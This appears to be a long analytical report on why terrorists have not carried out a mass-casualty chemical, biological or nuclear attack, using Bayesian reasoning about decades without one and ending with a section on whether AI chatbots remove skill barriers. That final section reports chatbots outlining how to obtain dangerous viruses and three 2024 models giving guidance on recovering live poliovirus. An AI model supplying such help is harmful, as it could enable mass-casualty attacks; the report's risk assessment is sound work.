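### Mowatt-Larssen's explanations

In January 2010 Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, asked why al-Qaeda had not carried out an attack with such weapons. He had led the American government's effort after September 2001 to find out whether the group had any. He offered several explanations and thought there might be some truth in each:

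- The American response to September 11 largely destroyed al-Qaeda as it had existed before, and may have disrupted its weapons programmes.
- Its leaders wanted to match or exceed September 11 and would not settle for a small attack.
- A working nuclear bomb is extremely hard to get, and al-Qaeda probably learned from its work on anthrax that germs are hard to control.
- Tighter security in the United States made any large attack more difficult.
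- The leaders' talk of such weapons may have been a bluff to frighten enemies and encourage followers.
- They may have wanted their enemies to look for weapons of mass destruction while they prepared something else.

Only the disruption of al-Qaeda and the tighter security are forms of prevention. The other explanations concern what al-Qaeda wanted or was able to do.

Mowatt-Larssen cites a plot from late 2002 or early 2003 as evidence of al-Qaeda's high ambitions. A Bahraini cell planned to release cyanide gas in the New York subway, but Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, cancelled the attack for "something better". If this account is right, al-Qaeda itself called off one of its best-known chemical plots against the United States. The account also supports Mowatt-Larssen's view that the group could have carried out small attacks by then if it had wanted to.

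Al-Qaeda did most of its nuclear and biological work in the years before September 2001, so the American invasion may well have cut that work short. High ambitions don't explain why the large projects failed. Zawahiri ran the anthrax project himself, but on Leitenberg's account the group still lacked a dangerous strain and competent staff, so it had a long way to go, and nobody can say how far it would have got with another five years in Afghanistan.

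Even if the invasion was decisive, it doesn't excuse most of the failed forecasts, because the forecasters already knew that al-Qaeda had lost its Afghan bases. In June 2003 the American government warned of a high probability of an al-Qaeda attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years. Allison and Perry made their forecasts in 2004, and the WMD Commission made its own in 2008. Prevention can explain a failed forecast only if governments later did more than the forecaster had allowed for.

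### Arrests and seizures

If the police had stopped a series of catastrophes, some of the people they arrested should have been close to having a weapon. In most known cases, such as the ricin plots in Britain and Cologne, the plotters were far from having one. Good police work often means catching people early, and these arrests may have saved lives. But we can't conclude from an early arrest that the plotter would otherwise have killed hundreds.

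Governments may have kept more alarming cases secret, although they also have good reason to publicise their successes. The search for al-Qaeda members inside the United States is a partial check on this possibility. In *The 9/11 Anniversary* (2016), Mueller recalls that intelligence officials told reporters in 2002 that between 2,000 and 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives were at large in the country. Within a few years the FBI had concluded that there were practically none. Mueller adds that the United States had legally admitted millions of foreigners since 2001 and that apparently not one was an agent sent by al-Qaeda. Tighter visa rules may have discouraged the group from sending anyone, but if the police had constantly been breaking up a large network, they would have made many more arrests.

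Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director (not the skeptic John Mueller), told senators in 2005, "I remain very concerned about what we are not seeing." Mowatt-Larssen similarly thought that analysts were too ready to treat a lack of information as a lack of threat. This worry is sensible over a few months, when a plot might be well hidden, but it becomes less persuasive after the government has searched hard for many years, because some of the hidden plots should have come to light.

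Seizures of nuclear material provide another test. The International Atomic Energy Agency recorded 4,626 incidents of nuclear or other radioactive material outside official control between 1993 and 2025. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the last in 1994. Most traffickers were opportunists with few resources and little technical skill, although a few cases in the past decade looked better organised.

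The police therefore seem to have caught few smugglers who were taking enough uranium for a bomb to a terrorist. Guarding the uranium may still have helped. If better locks kept it in the building, there would be little to seize, which fits the lack of kilogram seizures since 1994. But that lack also fits a market that never had real buyers. The agency doesn't know how many sales succeeded, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

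The agency's figures are more informative about dirty bombs, because protection has often failed. The agency counts 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993, about 400 of them during transport. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the material has not been recovered in more than 59% of the transport cases, or roughly 240. Yet terrorists are not known to have killed anyone with a dirty bomb. Many of the stolen sources may be too weak to do much harm, but prevention can't be the main reason for the absence of dirty bombs if thieves have taken radioactive material so often. Lack of interest is a better explanation. Mowatt-Larssen says al-Qaeda consistently preferred to seek a real nuclear bomb.

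### Groups that had room to work

If prevention was the main obstacle, groups that escaped it should have done much better. Three of the four most serious programmes operated for years with relatively little interference, and the fourth can be compared with them.

| Group | Freedom to work | Best result | What ended the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | Years of little attention from the police | Sarin attacks that killed about 20 people | Police action after the Tokyo attack |
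| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, to 2001 | Taliban protection | Crude poisons, but no dangerous strain of anthrax | American invasion |
| Al-Abud network, 2003–2004 | Little, since American forces occupied Iraq | A few mortar rounds filled with chemicals | American investigators |
| Islamic State, 2014–2017 | Its own territory, taxes and recruits | Poor-quality mustard agent, with few or no deaths | Military defeat |

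The two groups that made and used a military chemical agent both worked with little police interference, which suggests that police pressure does keep some groups from getting that far. But this freedom was not enough to make groups capable of mass killing. The three groups that had it made crude weapons, and none of them killed a hundred people with a CBRN weapon.

Islamic State is the most useful case because it had much of what terrorists usually lack. No police force could raid its workshops in Mosul, it could recruit openly, and it didn't need to hide its staff from one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy hinders terrorists' technical work, but Islamic State was largely free of that secrecy and its chemical weapons were still poor.

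Even so, the group was fighting on several fronts under American air attack. By September 2016, according to Mueller, it was steadily losing territory and the flow of foreign fighters may have fallen by 90%. It had perhaps three favourable years, while state biological programmes have taken much longer. Its leaders may also have seen little point in such weapons when they were capturing cities with guns and truck bombs. So its failure is good evidence that money and territory aren't enough to produce a mass-casualty chemical weapon quickly, but weaker evidence about what a group devoted to biological weapons could do in ten undisturbed years.

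Islamic State's failure is almost no evidence about nuclear weapons, because the group found only a little uranium in a university laboratory and never had the chance to show whether it could make a bomb. The early 1990s are a better test because Soviet material was then at its least secure. Aum and al-Qaeda both had money and tried to buy what they needed, but failed. But even if each attempt had the 20% chance of success that Bunn assumed for the black market, both would fail 64% of the time.

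### Whether the world acted decisively

The WMD Commission's forecast for 2013 applied only if the world failed to act "decisively and with great urgency". The commission worked for an extra year and assessed the response itself.

In October 2009 the WMD Commission's *The Clock is Ticking* (2009) reported that the American government had taken some of the necessary steps, but these had "not kept pace" with the growing abilities of its enemies. Three months later the commission's chairman and vice-chairman gave the government 17 grades in *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010). An A meant the government had fully adopted a recommendation or taken significant steps towards a long-term goal, and an F meant it had done nothing. The table gives the main grades, and the exact marks for the biological ones come from CIDRAP News' *US flunks on ability to blunt bio attack* (2010).

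| Recommendation | Grade |
|---|---|
| Rapid response to a biological attack | F |
| Tighter oversight of high-security laboratories | D+ |
| Disease surveillance | C |
| Plan to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention | B+ |
| Review of security for dangerous microbes | A |
| Strategy for tracing microbes used in an attack | A |
| Work with Russia, nuclear security programmes and non-proliferation | Two in the B range, one in the C range |
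| Policy towards Pakistan | Incomplete |
| Reform of congressional oversight | F |
| Recruiting national security experts | F |

The chairmen concluded that the risk had "continued to grow". They wrote that on the current course an attack was likely "within a very few years", probably with a biological weapon, and that it would fundamentally change life in the world's democracies. So in January 2010 they thought the world had not met their condition and the forecast still stood. Because they described an attack with such large effects, it is hard to accept Sokolski's suggestion that a single deadly letter would have fulfilled the forecast as they understood it.

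The grades are limited evidence. They cover only the United States, although the condition referred to the whole world, and they measure effort rather than change in risk. The White House also disputed them, complaining that the commission had given too little credit to a new national strategy against biological threats, according to Fox News' *WH responds to WMD report*. A government could also have acted decisively in the four years that remained.

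There is little sign that prevention explains the absence of a biological catastrophe. The 2009 report estimated that developing the necessary vaccines and drugs would take $3.39 billion a year, while the administration had asked for $305 million. CIDRAP News' *Biodefense report card says US still unprepared* reported that a research centre founded after the commission closed had again given the country many Ds and Fs for its readiness for biological attacks. Yet no biological attack of the kind the chairmen described took place. The commission also hoped that better readiness would deter terrorists by making an attack less deadly, but this deterrent can't have worked if the country wasn't ready.

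A defender of the forecast could point instead to the war on al-Qaeda, in which American forces killed many of the group's leaders in Pakistan and then bin Laden in May 2011. But that campaign was well under way by January 2010, and the chairmen praised it in the same document in which they said the risk was growing. They also allowed for good luck, writing that an attack might fail, as the attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit did on Christmas Day 2009, or that the hostile groups might become less dangerous for other reasons. If any of these explanations could excuse the forecast, it would be almost impossible to refute, so it is fairer to count the biological part as a miss.

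The nuclear part is less clear. The government got better marks for its nuclear work, and President Obama had promised to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium during the forecast period. The world did not fully meet the condition, but the commissioners could reasonably say that governments did more than the commission had expected.

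### What would happen if protection were relaxed

Low intent, low ability, interdiction and luck could each explain why no catastrophe has occurred, but they have different implications for future risk. Interdiction here means any outside action that stops a willing group, from locking a vault to conducting a police raid.

| Explanation | What the record should contain | If governments relaxed protection |
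|---|---|---|
| Little intent | Few serious programmes and small budgets | Little change until a new group wants mass death |
| Little ability | Failures even where groups were left alone | More crude attacks, but few catastrophic ones until the skill becomes easier to get |
| Interdiction | Advanced plots stopped late, or failed attempts to get well-guarded material | Catastrophic attacks soon become more frequent |
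| Luck | Several near misses | The danger was already high, and would rise further if protection had been helping |

The record contains few near misses, which counts against luck as the main explanation. Low intent and low ability fit the record best, because there were few serious programmes and groups with the freedom to operate failed repeatedly. There is much less direct evidence that interdiction prevented a catastrophe, but securing dangerous materials leaves fewer traces than police raids do.

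These explanations can all be true at once, and their shares of the credit need not add up to 100%. Suppose interdiction stops 80% of determined groups and lack of skill defeats 90% of the rest, so that 2% succeed. If every group had the skill, 20% would succeed, ten times as many. Without interdiction, most groups would still fail, but 10% would succeed, five times as many as with it. Evidence that terrorists were incompetent therefore does not show that governments could safely stop guarding uranium.

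### Why nuclear and biological weapons differ

Like Allison's testimony, the commission's 2009 report treated nuclear terrorism as preventable and bioterrorism as much harder to prevent. It added that dangerous microbes exist in nature and in sick people as well as in laboratories, and that working with them doesn't require a large plant that a satellite could spot. The commissioners therefore wanted most of the effort against biological weapons to go into limiting the harm from an attack.

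If they were right about this, protection can't be the main reason there has been no catastrophic biological attack. But the chairmen also wrote in 2010 that developing and using biological weapons was "well within" al-Qaeda's present capabilities. If al-Qaeda wanted such weapons, could make them and faced no strong barrier, it is hard to explain why no attack came. The chairmen were most likely wrong about al-Qaeda's ability. The group had tried to develop anthrax and failed, and the commission had said in its original report only that al-Qaeda would acquire the capability if it recruited skilled scientists.

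Securing dangerous microbes still matters against people who already have the skill to use them. The 2009 report notes that, unlike in 2001, every American laboratory holding the most dangerous microbes must register with the government and have its staff cleared. This makes theft by an outsider harder but does less to stop an attack by an insider, and the FBI thought an insider had sent the anthrax letters.

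For nuclear weapons, it is much harder to separate the effects of low ability and good protection, because a group without uranium cannot show whether it could build a bomb. A small amount of evidence suggests that protection was not the only obstacle. A Venezuelan research reactor ended its research in 1991, but its 13.5 kilograms of enriched uranium stayed there until NNSA removed it in 2026, and there is no public sign that terrorists tried to steal it in those 35 years. But if a capable group does appear, it will find less uranium within reach than it would have in 1991, mainly because of the removal programmes.

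## How far decades without a catastrophe should move an estimate

No mass-casualty CBRN attack has occurred in the 25 years since September 2001, through some mix of good protection and terrorist incompetence. An analyst can use that record to estimate the yearly risk without knowing how much each contributed. But the estimate assumes the guards, police raids and removal programmes of those years, and may be too low for a world without them.

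### What zero events rule out

Suppose catastrophes strike at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. Divide a year into *n* short intervals, each with a chance *r*/*n* of a catastrophe. The chance that all of them pass quietly is (1 − *r*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*r*) as the intervals get shorter. Over *T* years, the chance of no catastrophe is

e^(−*rT*).

If a catastrophe happened once every twenty years on average (a rate of 5% a year), the chance of 25 years without one would be e^(−1.25), or 29%.

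Statisticians usually take the highest rate that fits a clean record to be the one that would make the record only 5% likely. Setting e^(−*rT*) equal to 0.05 gives *r* = 3.0/*T*. This is the "rule of three", which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives similarly for repeated trials. For 25 years it gives 12% a year. The clean record therefore excludes, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 12%, which leaves 5% possible and doesn't make 12% likely.

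Of the forecasts that named a probability, only Garwin's 20% a year fails this test. Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007) quotes the figure from his March 2007 testimony, and the 19 years since then rule out rates above about 16%. The WMD Commission's December 2008 forecast implies at least 13% a year, and the years since then rule out only rates above 17%. Even this comparison is strict, because it extends both forecasts well past their deadlines.

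The reliability of a count of zero also depends on how thorough the search was. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before concluding anything from their absence. Nobody could overlook a nuclear explosion in a city, but a deliberate outbreak might be mistaken for a natural one, so the zero is slightly less certain for biological weapons.

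### Starting from ignorance

The 12% is an upper bound. To get a best estimate, the analyst also needs a prior: how likely she thought each possible rate was before looking at the record.

The oldest solution comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has always risen. He treated every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) compares his answer with that of the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who used a prior with more weight near 0 and 1. A third rule, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) attributes to Haldane, a British geneticist, gives half the weight to the hypothesis that the event never happens and spreads the other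 half evenly, as Laplace did.

The table applies all three to *n* = 25 clean years. The ten-year figures allow for the estimate falling as more clean years pass.

| Prior | Chance of an event next year | With 25 clean years | Over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/(*n* + 2) | 3.7% | 28% |
| Jeffreys | 1/(2*n* + 2) | 1.9% | 15% |
| Haldane | 1/(*n* + 2)² | 0.14% | 1% |

Martin and colleagues object that Laplace's prior and Jeffreys's should give the same answer if both express ignorance. They propose a method that needs no prior, and its answers generally fall between those from the two priors. They describe the differences as small, which is true of the chance that the sun rises (96.3% or 98.1%). But the chance of a disaster corresponds to the chance that the sun doesn't rise (3.7% or 1.9%), which differs by a factor of two.

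Laplace's ten-year figure is close to the 29% that Lugar's respondents gave on average for a nuclear attack, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't support their estimate. Laplace's prior and Jeffreys's both imply a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the first year, and 25 years without one are too few to outweigh that high starting estimate. Laplace warned that someone who understood the movements of the heavens would be far more confident about the sunrise than his rule allowed. Similarly, someone who has studied why Aum and al-Qaeda failed knows much more than the number of years without a catastrophe.

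Haldane's prior errs in the other direction by giving too much weight to "never", since no law of nature prevents a terrorist from killing a thousand people with a germ. But if "never" means "not with the skills terrorists have had so far", the prior is close to Leitenberg's view. The gap between Haldane's 0.14% and Laplace's 3.7% comes entirely from what each assumed before counting any years. Downes and Hobbs point out that an analyst's subjective probabilities have to be consistent with one another, but two consistent analysts can still disagree.

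### Updating an expert's number

A better prior than ignorance is what the experts believed. The mean answer in Lugar's survey for a nuclear attack, 29.2% over ten years, implies about 3.4% a year, or one attack every 29 years. A convenient way to express such a belief is a gamma distribution, which has two settings, *a* and *b*. It works as if the analyst had already watched for *b* years and seen *a* events, so her estimate is *a*/*b*. After *T* more years without an event, it becomes

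*a*/(*b* + *T*).

A broad prior, or one held without much confidence, could have *a* = 1 and *b* = 29. The 21 years without a nuclear attack since the survey then lower the estimate to 1/(29 + 21), or 2% a year. The survey's question also covered attacks by governments, and there were none of those either.

How far the estimate falls depends on how sure the analyst was of it. An analyst who held the same 3.4% as confidently as if they had seen four attacks in 116 years would lower it only to 2.9%. One who was much less sure, with evidence equivalent to half an attack in 14.5 years, would lower it to 1.4%.

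The spread of the respondents' answers, a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, is a less arbitrary measure of confidence. If the prior for the ten-year risk has that spread, two decades without a catastrophe lower the estimate from 29% to about 15%, or 1.6% a year. The spread may understate the uncertainty, since the respondents' errors are probably correlated.

With the broad prior, the record lowers an initial estimate *r*₀ by a factor of

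1 + *r*₀*T*.

The term *r*₀*T* is the number of catastrophes the forecaster should have expected by now. For the Lugar panel it is 0.7, so the panel's estimate should fall by a factor of 1.7. Garwin should have expected about four, so his estimate of 20% a year should fall by a factor of about five, to roughly 4%. Someone who started at 0.1% a year should lower that estimate by only about 2% of its value, to just under 0.1%. No single discount suits every warning, because the same quiet decades should lower a high estimate by a larger proportion than a low one.

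### Where silence is strong evidence and where it is weak

Suppose an analyst thinks the true rate of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% a year. Twenty-five years without a catastrophe had a 97.5% chance of occurring at the lower rate and a 28.7% chance at the higher one. That record is therefore 3.4 times as probable at the lower rate, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 3.4 to 1 for the lower rate, which leaves a 23% probability that the higher rate is correct.

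Her average estimate falls from 2.55% a year to 1.2%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 5% hypothesis, which she now considers unlikely, so she shouldn't plan as if the lower rate were established. It would take 60 clean years in all to reduce the probability she gives the 5% hypothesis to one in twenty.

The next table replaces the 5% with other rates, each starting level with 0.1%.

| Higher rate | Chance of 25 clean years | Weight left on the higher rate |
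|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% | 23% |
| 2% | 61% | 38% |
| 1% | 78% | 44% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 49% |

The decades without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10% or more, moderate evidence against 5%, and weak evidence against anything below about 1%. Most of the famous warnings implied between 7% and 20% a year, so the record counts against them. It doesn't establish that the risk is negligible, because at 1% a year there would most likely have been no catastrophe in that time.

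Wars illustrate the lower end of the table. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb's book on extreme events, gives an average gap of 102 years between conflicts with more than 10 million casualties. At that rate, any given 25-year period has a 78% chance of containing no such war, so a quiet quarter-century is weak evidence that such wars are over.

More years without a catastrophe can't settle every disagreement either. Martin and colleagues discuss an objection by the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that evidence doesn't change the relative standing of two theories that predict it equally well. A decade without a catastrophe hardly favours Mueller's tiny estimate over a forecast of 1%, because both predict such a decade almost equally well.

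### Warners and skeptics compared

The table uses likelihood ratios to compare each actual forecast with that of a mild skeptic, who gives the same event a 5% chance per decade. Each ratio covers the forecast's own period and assumes that the event did not happen.

| Forecast | Chance it gave to no event | Ratio in the skeptic's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, nuclear mean (ten years) | 71% | 1.3 to 1 |
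| Lugar survey, combined risk (ten years) | 30% | 3.2 to 1 |
| Allison, 2004 (ten years) | Under 50% | Over 1.9 to 1 |
| Perry, 2004 (six years) | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| WMD Commission, 2008 (five years) | Under 50% | Over 1.9 to 1 |
| Garwin, 2007 (ten years) | 11% | 8.8 to 1 |

Most of these ratios are modest. A reader who began with equal confidence in the Lugar survey's combined estimate of 70% and the skeptic's 5% should now think there is a 24% chance that the survey's estimate is the right one of the two. A reader who began with ten times as much confidence in the survey's estimate as in the skeptic's should still favor it by about three to one. Garwin's estimate did far worse, and if his yearly figure is applied to all 19 years, the ratio against it grows to about 60 to 1.

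Multiplying the ratios together would be a mistake, because Allison's decade overlaps with Garwin's by seven years, and it would count the absence of a nuclear attack in those years twice.

The ratio against Allison may also be too high, because his forecast assumed that governments would "stay on autopilot", as he put it in a 2008 article on the Belfer Center's website. If governments did more, and this cut the risk from 50% to 25%, the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1.

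A single attack would have changed the comparison much more than a decade without one did. If the chlorine bombs in Iraq count as the major chemical attack in Lugar's question, the survey's estimate of the probability of such an attack was 70% and the skeptic's was 5%. The attack would then favour the survey by 14 to 1, and it would take more than two further decades without an attack to cancel that advantage.

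### Counting attempts instead of years

Counting each failed attempt as a trial does not lower the ceiling on annual risk. START's 593 cases include no mass-casualty success, which puts a ceiling of 3/593, or 0.5%, on the chance that an attempt succeeds. This is far below a ceiling of several percent a year only because it covers a single attempt, and the cases occurred over 35 years, at about 17 a year. Multiplying the ceiling per attempt by the number of attempts a year gives 8.6% a year, the same ceiling the rule of three gives from the 35 years without a success, with no need to count attempts.

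Counting attempts helps only if their number or quality changes. If attempts became twice as frequent but were otherwise similar, the upper limit on the yearly risk would double.

The four serious programmes are a fairer sample. The rule of three is meant for samples above 30, so the 95% upper bound on their success rate has to be calculated exactly. For four failures it is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. The count alone therefore can't rule out that a programme like Aum's would succeed half the time. The case that such programmes are much less likely to succeed depends on how far these four were from success.

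Near misses should raise the estimate, and nearer ones should raise it more. Bunn (2008), in *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, told the US Senate that two teams of armed men had attacked South Africa's Pelindaba nuclear site in November 2007, when it held hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The motive remains unclear, and no uranium is known to have gone missing. If the men did want uranium for a bomb, they had a 5.6% chance of setting one off under Bunn's earlier model. One such attack every 25 years would mean a catastrophe rate of about 0.2% a year.

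A group caught with enough uranium for a bomb would be much more alarming. By Bunn's figures, a group with that much has a 28% chance of building and detonating one, so one such case every 25 years would imply about a 1.1% chance of a detonation each year.

### Uneven and changing years

The basic formula also assumes that the years are independent. If one capable group would carry out several attacks before anyone stopped it, attacks would cluster, and long quiet periods would be normal even with a high average. For example, if attacks averaged 0.05 a year but came in groups of five, the chance of 25 years without an attack would be 78%, up from 29% if they were independent. The 95% upper limit on the average would rise from 0.12 attacks a year to 0.6.

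Deadly terrorism in general seems to come in bursts. The number of deadly attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (Ross and Markwick, 2026) therefore uses a model in which each very deadly day makes another more likely soon afterwards. Ross and Markwick fitted the model to most of RAND's data for 1968 to 2009 and used it to predict the worst day in the last five years of that period. Its 90% range was 194 to 2,464 deaths above their threshold, and the actual figure was 484. The prediction was correct, but the range was too wide to be much use to a planner.

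The rate may also have changed over the period. *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* argues that terrorists' past failure to use advanced biology doesn't show that they will never use it, because the techniques and know-how are spreading. If the rate has been rising, the early years are weak evidence about the present. The table converts the 25 years without a catastrophe into the equivalent number of years at today's rate.

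| How the rate has changed | Equivalent clean years | 95% ceiling on today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25 | 12% |
| Doubled every ten years | 12 | 25% |
| Doubled every five years | 7 | 43% |
| Halved every ten years | 67 | 4.5% |

The last row applies if the risk has been falling, as it may have for nuclear weapons because uranium has been removed from dozens of countries. In that case, the quiet years are stronger evidence of a low risk today than the same number of quiet years under a constant risk. An analyst might reasonably use the last row for nuclear weapons and one of the middle rows for biological ones. The ceilings are only upper limits, so even a rising rate may still be very low if it began close to zero.

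### What smaller attacks reveal about large ones

So far the calculations have used only the number of catastrophes, which is zero. Smaller attacks are far more common, and if their sizes follow a regular pattern, that pattern can be extended to sizes nobody has yet seen.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks of all kinds from 1968 to 2007 to estimate how likely an attack at least as large as September 11 had been. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the number of deaths roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor, here about 25. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large attacks are rare but far more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do.

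They removed September 11 from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks and fitted a power law to each. On average, these curves gave each attack a 2.7 in 100,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the toll they used for New York. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives 0.36 expected events and a 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30%, chance of at least one. Letting the starting point of the tail vary raised the estimate to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Two other types of curve that fitted the data about as well gave 19% and 11%.

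The best argument against being reassured by decades without a catastrophe comes from Clauset and Woodard's study of terrorist attacks. By the end of 2000, 33 years of data included no attack on the scale of September 11, yet they got similar results when they used only the attacks up to 1998. Anyone who had looked at the sizes of ordinary attacks then could have seen that a far larger one was quite possible.

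Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied even more. If terrorism continued at its 2007 level of about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack as large as September 11 was between 19% and 46%, depending on the curve. With 400 attacks a year it was 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. No single attack in those years killed that many people. At the 2007 level, that outcome was only 1.5 times as likely under the lowest forecast as under the highest, so another decade without such an attack did little to show which curve was right.

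Other statisticians questioned how precise such estimates are. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on simulated data with known probabilities. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of these, the method also tended to make the tail too heavy, which would exaggerate the danger. Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2013) that more flexible curves risk fitting chance patterns in the data, and that only the power law had a published explanation of why attack sizes would follow it. They also conceded that statistics offers no clear way to choose between curves that fit the data well but disagree about large events.

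These results don't apply directly to CBRN weapons. Clauset and Woodard observed that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been so rare at every size that this outweighs their heavier tail. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used a much heavier tail for such attacks. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack only about three times rarer. They extended this to attacks that kill five billion people, in a calculation they labelled naive.

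START's data allow a rough check at the lower end. If each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack three times rarer, about one in ten of the 65 attacks with confirmed deaths from the agent, or six or seven, should have killed at least a hundred people. None did, which would have a chance of about 1 in 700 if that pattern held. The pattern may fit injuries better than deaths, since the paper's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum's, and nearly all of those people survived. If large chemical and biological attacks were instead as rare relative to small ones as in terrorism generally, the expected number would be only 0.1, so finding none would be unsurprising.

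The absence of a chemical or biological catastrophe is therefore fairly strong evidence against the heaviest tail. Given the number of small attacks, that tail should have produced several large ones. There is no similar test for nuclear weapons, since terrorists have never set off even a small one.

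## Whether AI removes the barriers that held before

The years without a catastrophe are good evidence about today's risk only if terrorists still face the obstacles that stopped them before. Artificial intelligence is the most obvious reason they might not. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a scientific procedure and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda could get that help only from the few specialists they recruited. The argument is mostly about biological weapons, because a nuclear bomb still requires uranium or plutonium, which AI can't supply.

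### Why the old record may still apply

Governments began to worry about chatbots and biological weapons in 2023, partly because of a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students asked chatbots how someone might obtain a dangerous virus, and within an hour they had the names of four and an outline of how to proceed. That autumn the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make such weapons easier to build, and the Biden administration ordered a study of the danger.

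Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought much of the alarm was hype. They argued that anyone with above-average search skills could already find most or all of what the chatbots offered. Like earlier skeptics, they thought skill was a greater obstacle than materials, because living organisms behave unpredictably at every stage of the work. They considered the AI of the time unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. That forecast appears to have held so far, but two years is a very short test for such a rare event.

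In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded that the chatbots then available to the public added no meaningful risk beyond that of the internet. That assessment is now out of date. But they also pointed out that information is only one of the things an attacker needs, which is still true, and they found no good studies of how much more likely an attack becomes when attackers have better information.

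Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended her 2014 argument about the need for experienced teams to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026). She points out that since the 1980s people have repeatedly expected new technologies to put biological weapons within reach of the untrained. DNA synthesis, synthetic biology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR all prompted such warnings.

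Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example of the difficulty is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed it sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it until the original scientists came to work beside them. Achieving production took five years, including three years of experiments to adapt the process to the new site. She attributes the delay to several kinds of tacit knowledge that written instructions leave out. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know which of their habits matter, and some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Making a weapon also involves many stages that require different skills, and a failure at any stage can ruin the rest.

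The Stepnogorsk case is strong evidence that instructions are not enough, because the staff were professionals with state funding. But they were trying to supply an army, and a terrorist group might settle for much less. A written protocol also couldn't answer their questions about what had gone wrong, whereas a chatbot will at least try. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a user without training can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and that even a correct answer doesn't give the user the skill to apply it.

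The false alarms about earlier technologies are weaker evidence. If each of the three she names had a 50% chance of making these weapons easy to build, there was still a one-in-eight chance that none would. AI also differs from them because it gives advice as well as tools.

According to Peter Bergen's article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in May 2026, much like Hoffman, that terrorists typically favour accessible and reliable technologies. Unlike the argument about skill, this one could hold even if AI advice became excellent, as long as guns and trucks remained easier to use.

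### Whether words can replace practice

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue the opposite in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND. They think developers are wrong to count on tacit knowledge to stop novices. As a University of Virginia researcher explains in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they break practical skill down into separate abilities and argue that an AI model can put guidance on each into words, so that the knowledge is no longer tacit.

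Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who attacked Oslo and a youth camp in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he used the internet to teach himself how to make a large bomb, solving one practical problem after another. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work alone. But Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded, so his case is little evidence of how many others tried and gave up. Unlike pathogens, explosives also don't mutate or die in storage. And even this unusually capable amateur killed more people with guns (69, at the camp) than with his bomb (eight).

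Breivik's case is also a problem for the argument about AI, because he managed without it. If amateurs could already learn such things from the internet in 2011, lack of skill can't be the main reason why biological attacks have been so rare. The most likely reason is that few people wanted to carry one out, and AI doesn't change that. Brent and McKelvey could answer that hardly anyone has Breivik's persistence, and that a plotter with AI's help would need less of it. The positions of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Leitenberg, which depend on skill being scarce, would offer little reassurance if AI ever supplied that skill.

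They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a demanding laboratory task. This is good evidence that the information was available from ordinary chatbots despite any safeguards, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow it.

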